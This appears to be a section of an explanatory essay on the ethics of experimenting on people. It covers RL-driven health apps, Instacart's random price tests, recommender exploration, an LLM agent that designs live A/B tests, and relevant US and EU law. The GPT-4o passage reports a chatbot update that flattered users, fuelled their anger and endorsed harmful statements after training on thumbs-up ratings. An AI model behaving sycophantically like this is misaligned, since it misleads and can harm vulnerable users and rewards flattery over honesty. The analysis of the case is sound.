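*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported in February that industry groups objected to the draft E20 guideline because it would make them justify adaptive designs more thoroughly than conventional ones. E20 was still a draft in mid-2026. *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, a summary of that June's ICH assembly by the Swiss regulator Swissmedic, lists only an annex on good clinical practice as newly final.

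### Health apps that learn from participants

Researchers have used bandit and RL algorithms more freely in trials of health apps, where a bad choice usually means an unhelpful message. The first version of HeartSteps, which encourages people to walk more, was tested on 37 inactive but healthy adults for 42 days. At each of five times a day, it sent a suggestion with a fixed 30% probability. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes the second version, a 90-day trial for people with raised blood pressure. An RL algorithm decides at each of the five daily times whether to send a suggestion, and it learns from the steps that a fitness tracker records.

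Oralytics uses an electric toothbrush with sensors to encourage people to brush their teeth. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) describes a plan for a trial of about 70 people over ten weeks. The algorithm, a form of Thompson sampling that takes each person's situation into account, would make a decision before each morning and evening brushing, or 140 decisions per person.

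These apps divide the risk differently from the ECMO trials. Each infant was assigned a treatment once, and only later infants could benefit from the result. An Oralytics user who gets a useless message on the first day can get better ones for the next ten weeks. The apps also limit exploration by making only a few decisions a day. Both teams built on earlier work. The HeartSteps researchers ran the first version to help design the second, and the Oralytics team had records of 32 people's brushing over 28 days from an earlier study.

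Because the algorithm runs without a person approving each decision, the Oralytics team also had to plan for faults. Trella, Nahum-Shani and Yan (2024) argue in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that such an algorithm must safeguard participants and keep the data useful for later analysis. They propose planning for problems before the trial and monitoring the algorithm in real time. The two aims can require different checks. For example, a fault that stopped all messages might do participants little harm but would leave researchers unable to tell whether the messages worked.

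It is also hard to tell whether an algorithm has learned what suits each person. Suppose it sends one participant most suggestions in the evening. That person may respond better in the evening, or a few chance results may have misled the algorithm. *Did we personalize?* (2023) uses resampling to distinguish these explanations in HeartSteps. The general idea is to simulate the trial many times with no real difference between situations and see how often the same pattern appears. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) also uses resampling to re-examine the Oralytics algorithm's design and behavior.

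These analyses measure how well the algorithms learned, not who received the least helpful messages. Outside researchers can't easily investigate who did in HeartSteps, because its data policies prevent the team from releasing records from the second and third versions. Small trials would also make the answer uncertain. In a trial of 70 people, a group that makes up 10% of participants has only seven members, and 140 decisions for each of them can't show whether those seven are typical of the wider group.

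## What has happened when online services experimented on their users?

Unlike most patients in clinical trials, users of online services usually don't know when they are in an experiment, although such services experiment on far more people. Most of these experiments are A/B tests, in which a company randomly shows each person one of two versions of something and compares the results. Before a fixed A/B test starts, people at the company choose both versions and decide what share of users will see each. A bandit algorithm changes those shares as results come in. Some newer systems also choose what to test next, so users may see versions that nobody at the company has approved.

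### The Instacart price tests

In 2022 the American grocery delivery company Instacart bought Eversight, a firm whose software runs pricing experiments for retailers. In September 2025, researchers from Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, checked whether Instacart's shoppers saw different prices. Volunteers added the same 18 to 20 items from the same store to their online carts at the same time and sent in screenshots. The five tests covered three Safeway and two Target stores in four cities. According to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), 437 people submitted prices, and 193 submissions were complete enough to use.

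Seventy-four percent of the items appeared at more than one price. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington, DC, had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Among items with more than one price, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest difference was 23%. The totals for identical baskets varied less, by about 7% on average.

The figure of three quarters is a share of products, though some reports gave it as the share of shoppers who saw different prices. In a letter published by Senator Klobuchar's office (2025), a group of senators told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that the practice reached every person in the study.

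The investigation compares each price with the lowest one any shopper saw, which wasn't necessarily the normal price. At a Safeway in Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw a box of crackers at $4.89, and 8% saw it at $3.99. Instacart told the researchers that most customers see the standard price. If that was $4.89, the test gave the other shoppers a discount. But at a Target in Ohio, about 63% of shoppers saw a total of $84.43 or $84.81, while 13% saw $90.47 for the same basket. Those 13% would probably have paid about 7% extra because of the experiment.

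The investigation's best-known figure, a cost of about $1,200 a year, is 7% of what Instacart estimates a family of four spends on groceries. A family would pay that much more only if it always got high prices and was compared with a family that always got low ones. If Instacart drew new groups for each test, most of the difference would even out over a year. The researchers saw each shopper's prices only once, so they couldn't tell how long people stayed in a group.

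Instacart replied that the tests were short, that only ten retail partners used them, and that it assigned customers to prices at random within a product category and location. It said it used no personal or demographic data. The investigation found nothing to contradict this. Price differences by age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart were small and not statistically meaningful, although a sample of 193 volunteers could easily miss a modest difference. Instacart also said that brands using its advertising product may draw on behavioural data when they offer discounts.

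Target told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge for its own costs, and had been testing how large that charge should be.

Instacart's price tests were random, and it advertised the Eversight software as a way to optimise prices with AI. The investigation doesn't establish whether staff set all the test prices beforehand, as in a fixed A/B test, or whether the software chose later prices from earlier results.

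On 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the investigation came out, Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests immediately. It conceded that the tests had "missed the mark for some customers" but repeated that they had never relied on personal data or individual shopping behaviour. Retailers can still charge different prices at different stores. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* notes that Instacart also still allows tests of promotions and discounts. Those tests can cause problems too. During the investigation, every shopper at one Safeway saw ketchup at $4.99, but some saw it marked down from $5.29 and others from $5.59.

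### Does random assignment make a test fair?

Random assignment best addresses the first of the four grounds for calling exploration unfair, that the risk falls mainly on one group. If Instacart's account is right, two people shopping at the same store had the same chance of a high price. But an extra $6 on a basket still matters more to a poor family than to a rich one, and people who buy groceries online because they can't easily get to a shop would find it harder to avoid the tests.

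A lottery doesn't answer the second objection, that the people who bear the risk don't benefit. Instacart told retailers that Eversight could raise their sales by 1% to 3% and the extra profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%. A letter from House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026) quotes Instacart's pitch to Costco, which described setting prices according to how sensitive customers were to the price of each item. Instacart says that the tests help retailers keep essential items affordable. A store could use the results to cut the price of eggs, but it could also raise the price of something that shoppers check less carefully. What patients go through in a medical trial leads to better treatment for later patients, but shoppers in a price test may be helping a store find out how much more it can charge them.

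Shoppers also didn't consent. Instacart told retailers on its own website that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment". In a survey of 2,240 American adults, 72% of those who had used Instacart in the past year didn't want it to charge users different prices for any reason (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). Asking every shopper to sign a form would be excessive when only a few dollars are at stake. A notice next to the price would be enough to let people shop elsewhere, but it would make the test less informative because some shoppers would wait for a better price.

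A retailer can also learn more safely by charging everyone at a store the same price and comparing stores, or by changing the price from week to week. This takes longer because stores and weeks differ in other ways. Another option is to test only discounts, so that nobody pays more than the posted price. That wouldn't show how shoppers respond to an increase, which may be what the retailer most wants to know.

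### A chatbot update that tested well

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It also endorsed harmful statements, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode.

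Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of the model's behaviour, and the results looked good. It then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the formal evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' impressions and released the update.

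The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce it. The company began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

In this fixed A/B test, OpenAI's staff chose the two versions, and no algorithm decided what to try on whom. But the model had also learned from users during training, because the update added a reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test then used the same kind of ratings to judge the result. If people tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them more, and that will count as an improvement in a test based on their ratings.

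Most of the people exposed to GPT‑4o's sycophancy weren't in the test. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the test had involved only a small number. Without any test, the same people would have received the same update. OpenAI's mistake was to treat the result as evidence that the model was safe, when it showed only that users liked it.

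OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try new versions early. That would improve consent, but volunteers are a poor sample for finding this kind of harm, because someone in a mental health crisis is probably less likely to sign up than an enthusiast who follows the company's news.

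### How an average hides harm to a few people

If a group is small enough, nothing that happens to it can make the average fall. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable, and an update raises the share of satisfied users by 2 percentage points among everybody else. Even if satisfaction among the vulnerable users fell from 100% to zero, the overall change would be

$$0.99 \times 2 - 0.01 \times 100 = 0.98,$$

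so the update would still look like an improvement.

Looking at the group separately helps only if the company measures the right thing. A person whose delusions the chatbot confirms may like the response and press thumbs-up. The vulnerable group's satisfaction can then rise along with everyone else's, and even a perfect breakdown by group would not reveal the harm.

Harm is hard to measure directly when it affects few of the users in a test. Suppose the update doubles the risk of a serious episode among vulnerable users from 2% to 4%, and nobody else is at risk. In a test with 10,000 users on each version, 100 in each group are vulnerable, so the company can expect two episodes with the old version and four with the new one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the increase, a test would need about 114,000 users on each version, including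 1,140 vulnerable ones. The update would cause 100,000 extra episodes if the company released it to 500 million people.

The company could learn faster by recruiting more vulnerable people into the test, but those are the people the test is most likely to hurt. It would do better to start with methods that put nobody at risk, such as having experts write messages a person in crisis might send and checking the model's answers. OpenAI's new sycophancy evaluations are a step in that direction. The company can then use live tests to look for problems the experts didn't think of, with someone reading the worst conversations as well as checking the averages.

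### What does exploration cost a large recommender?

When a video or shopping service explores, the usual harm is that some people see things they like less. The benefit is harder to measure, because a video that gains an audience through exploration becomes available to everybody. In an ordinary A/B test, users in the group without exploration therefore also benefit from the discoveries, without being shown the videos that people didn't like.

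Su and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, report that ordinary A/B tests of exploration often show no change in engagement, or even a loss. In these tests, the comparison group can also benefit from what exploration discovers. To prevent this, the researchers split the videos as well as the users on one of the largest short-video services. One group received extra exploration within one set of videos, while the comparison group had a separate set and no extra exploration. In this test, exploration helped more videos find an audience, and the researchers linked that growth to a better experience for users in the long run.

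This is good evidence that a recommender can explore too little. It also confirms that the downside of exploring comes first, and that a short test mostly picks up that downside. Someone who leaves after a week, like the tourist who uses a navigation app once, gets only the dull videos, and an average over all users doesn't show how many people this happens to.

### Systems that design their own tests

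Most recommender experiments still depend on engineers, who think of a change, test it and decide what to try next. In *A/B Agent*, Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a system that does this work itself. Researchers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou and several universities built it around a large language model and tried it on a short-video shopping service. Bird and colleagues had warned about this kind of autonomous experimentation ten years earlier.

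The system searches records of past experiments for ideas that suit the current goal and writes a plan with specific settings. After a test, it compares the results with those of earlier versions, then either adjusts the settings or tries another idea. Each round was an ordinary A/B test on 10% of live traffic, with a control group of the same size, but the system rather than an engineer chose what to test next.

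The table shows how each round changed sales (the main target) and four "guardrail" measures that the system was supposed to protect. The last row shows the final result engineers achieved on the same problem.

| Version | Sales | Watch time | Live-stream sales | Sales across the platform | Orders across the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | +1.12% | −0.07% | −1.25% | −0.36% | +0.05% |
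| Round 2 | +2.57% | −0.03% | −1.14% | −0.12% | −0.09% |
| Round 3 | +2.90% | +0.09% | −0.11% | +0.64% | +0.18% |
| Round 4 | +3.25% | +0.02% | +0.29% | +0.31% | +0.03% |
| Round 5 | +4.83% | +0.08% | +0.81% | +0.19% | +0.29% |
| Engineers | +2.68% | −0.09% | −0.64% | +0.40% | +0.03% |

The system took five rounds and eight days, while the engineers took ten rounds and 14 days and ended with a smaller gain. Needing fewer rounds also helps users, since fewer of them get versions that don't work. The early rounds lowered most of the guardrail measures, so any harm fell on the people in those rounds. However, the confidence interval for every guardrail figure in the table includes zero, so neither the early losses nor the later gains on those measures are firmly established.

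Higher sales don't necessarily mean users were better off. In the last round, the value of sales rose by 4.8% but the number of orders rose by only 1.1%, which suggests that people mainly spent more on each order. They may have found better products or just more expensive ones.

Several safeguards apply before and during a test. Automatic rules check each plan, software and people review it, and the system rejects any plan that breaks important constraints. A language model also scores the plans. When checked against real outcomes, its scores for technical correctness ranked a successful plan above an unsuccessful one about 88% of the time, so such screening could spare users many bad experiments. Human reviewers can stop a plan that poses a risk to the system as a whole, but they don't change plans or question the system's estimate of their benefits.

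The guardrails themselves are all business measures averaged over users. The system combines them with the main target in a single score,

$$U = \sum_{j} w_j\,\rho_j\,\Delta y_j \;-\; \lambda \sum_{k} w_k \max(0,\, -\rho_k\,\Delta y_k),$$

where the first sum covers the target measures and the second the guardrails. $\Delta y$ is the measured change, $w$ is the weight of each measure, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for harm. The factor $\rho$, between 0 and 1, reflects confidence in the measurement. If $\rho$ is 0.5, a measured loss of 1.2% counts as only 0.6%.

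Discounting uncertain gains is sensible, but safe exploration methods do the opposite with uncertain harms. The conservative bandit rule of Wu and colleagues assumes the worst plausible result for an option until there is enough data to rule it out. If an operator added a guardrail for a small group, Jiang and colleagues' score would give harm to that group less weight, because measurements on few people are noisy. A simple repair would be to use the lowest plausible value for each guardrail. The early rounds in the table would then have scored much worse, and the system would have had to begin with smaller changes or less traffic.

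### Models that learn from deployment

Language models could also learn directly from their use. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this, which Microsoft researchers developed in March 2026. The model reads records of its interactions and writes general lessons from them. The developer then trains it to behave as it would if given those lessons, returns it to users, and repeats the process. The method needs only text describing what happened, not ratings or scores.

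Dong and colleagues tested it on two text-based puzzle games whose rules the models had to discover by playing. The models solved more puzzles after each cycle, and one model's answers also got shorter, falling to about 70% of their original length by the third cycle. No real users took part, so mistakes such as falling into a hole on the game board harmed nobody.

The method doesn't require the model to explore on purpose, since it learns from whatever it happens to do. It can still put users at risk if the model learns the wrong lesson. In a game, the feedback makes it clear that a move hit a wall, but a person who has received bad advice may thank the chatbot and leave. The model could then learn that the advice was good, much as the ratings misled OpenAI. In the published algorithm, the updated model goes straight back to users at the end of each cycle. That is fine for a game, but the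 developer of a service that gives people advice would need to test each update before release, be able to restore the previous version, and tell users that their conversations were training material.

### Is it wrong to object to experiments?

Companies that experiment on their users have a serious defence. They change their products all the time, and nobody asks for users' consent when a company imposes an untested change on everyone. It seems odd to object only to experiments, since trying a change on a few people first exposes fewer users to a mistake and makes the mistake easier to notice.

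Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, found that people often object to an experiment comparing two policies even when either policy alone would be acceptable. Their 16 studies had 5,873 participants and covered subjects from healthcare to the design of self-driving cars. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps that prevent infections. The director could print the steps on the doctors' badges, hang them on posters, or randomly assign patients to one method or the other to see which works better. Different participants judged each plan. They tended to accept using either method for everyone, but a larger share thought the experiment was inappropriate.

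The effect was just as strong among people with more education and among relevant professionals. It persisted when there was no reason to prefer one method to the other. Some participants seemed to think that a policy needs consent if it applies to half the population but not if it applies to everyone. Others seemed to think that experts should already know what works. Neither belief explained the whole effect.

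Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn replied that averaging could produce this result. Suppose half of the participants rate badges 5 out of 5 and posters 3, and the other half do the reverse. Each method averages 4. If everyone gives the experiment the same rating as the method they like less, the experiment averages 3. People then appear to dislike experiments, although each person dislikes only one of the methods. In their own studies of corporate experiments, the three researchers found that people accepted an experiment when they accepted all the policies in it. When one policy was unacceptable, people disliked the experiment less than they disliked that policy.

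In 2020, Heck, Meyer and colleagues tested this explanation by asking the same people to judge both policies and the experiment comparing them. Many still rated the experiment below the policy they liked least. So at least some people object to experiments as such, though how many seems to depend on the case.

The defence works best when the company would otherwise have imposed one of the two options on everybody and had no good reason to think either was worse. This is close to what doctors call equipoise. OpenAI's small test of its update meets the first condition, and a complaint about it would have to be about how the company interpreted the results. The defence is weaker when the experiment is the only reason anyone gets the worse option. A store that would never raise the price of crackers for everyone can't justify raising it for some customers by saying that it might have raised it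 for all of them. Deliberate exploration is often like this, because the system gives someone an option that already looks worse.

The defence also assumes that the company uses what it learns to benefit its users. People may reasonably accept a test of badges against posters, which can only help patients, but reject a test of how much they will pay for eggs.

### What does the law require?

Most of the American response to the Instacart tests has concerned prices based on personal data. New York has required companies to disclose such prices since November 2025. In January 2026 the state's attorney general demanded more information from Instacart, including how it had chosen the customers in its experiments, and Instacart replied that it was complying fully with the law (Godoy, 2026). In March the attorney general supported a ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Attorney General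 Endorses Ban on Prices Set by Algorithm* (2026).

Maryland passed the first state law restricting personalised grocery prices in April, and it took effect on 1 October. The law stops large food shops and delivery services from charging particular consumers more based on their personal data (DLA Piper, 2026), unless those consumers consent (Inside Privacy, 2026). Consumer Reports (2026) complained that the law had too many loopholes and weak enforcement.

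The FTC reportedly opened an investigation of Instacart in December 2025. That month Instacart also agreed to pay $60 million in refunds in a separate matter over delivery fees and subscriptions. In August 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on personalised pricing, but acknowledged that it lacks the power to ban the practice in all circumstances. In October it ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Uber and Walmart, to explain within 45 days how they set prices. James stresses that this is a study, not a finding that any of them broke the law.

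If Instacart's account of its tests is accurate, these rules would hardly have affected them.

| Rule | What brings a price under the rule | Would it cover a purely random test? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's disclosure law | An algorithm sets the price using the customer's personal data | No |
| Maryland's grocery law | The shop charges someone more because of their personal data | No |
| The FTC's proposed policy | Mainly personal data, but also implying that a price is the same for everyone when it isn't | Possibly |

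The FTC's reference to misleading customers is the most relevant here, because shoppers who see an ordinary price tag assume that everyone else sees the same price. A rule against misleading customers in this way would require companies to disclose price tests regardless of how they assigned people to prices. Rules about personal data protect people from targeting, which random assignment already prevents.

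American rules on human research, which grew out of the Belmont Report, mainly cover research that federal agencies carry out or fund, and trials of products such as drugs. They usually don't apply to a company that tests prices or chatbots with its own money.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to the medical model. Article 60 allows companies to test certain high-risk AI systems on people in real conditions before releasing them, including systems that decide who gets a loan, a job or a place at a school. The national authority must first approve the company's plan for the test. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once by another six. Someone must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and vulnerable people must have suitable protection.

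Article 61 requires informed consent. Before testing, the company must tell participants what the test is for, how long it will last, what their rights are and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their personal data. Law enforcement is exempt from asking for consent when doing so would make the test impossible.

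Amendments in 2026 postponed the main duties for these kinds of high-risk systems to December 2027. Articles 60 and 61 are in a different chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2026. When the European Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, it also wanted to extend Article 60 to AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

These articles would not have covered the Instacart tests or the GPT-4o update even in Europe. Grocery prices and general-purpose chatbots aren't on the list of high-risk uses, and Article 60 applies only to systems that aren't yet on the market. The second limit matters more for exploration. A bank that tests a new lending system on real applicants before launch must ask for their consent. If the bank waits until after launch to let the system make exploratory loans and refusals, Article 61 no longer applies, although the applicants may face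 the same risk.
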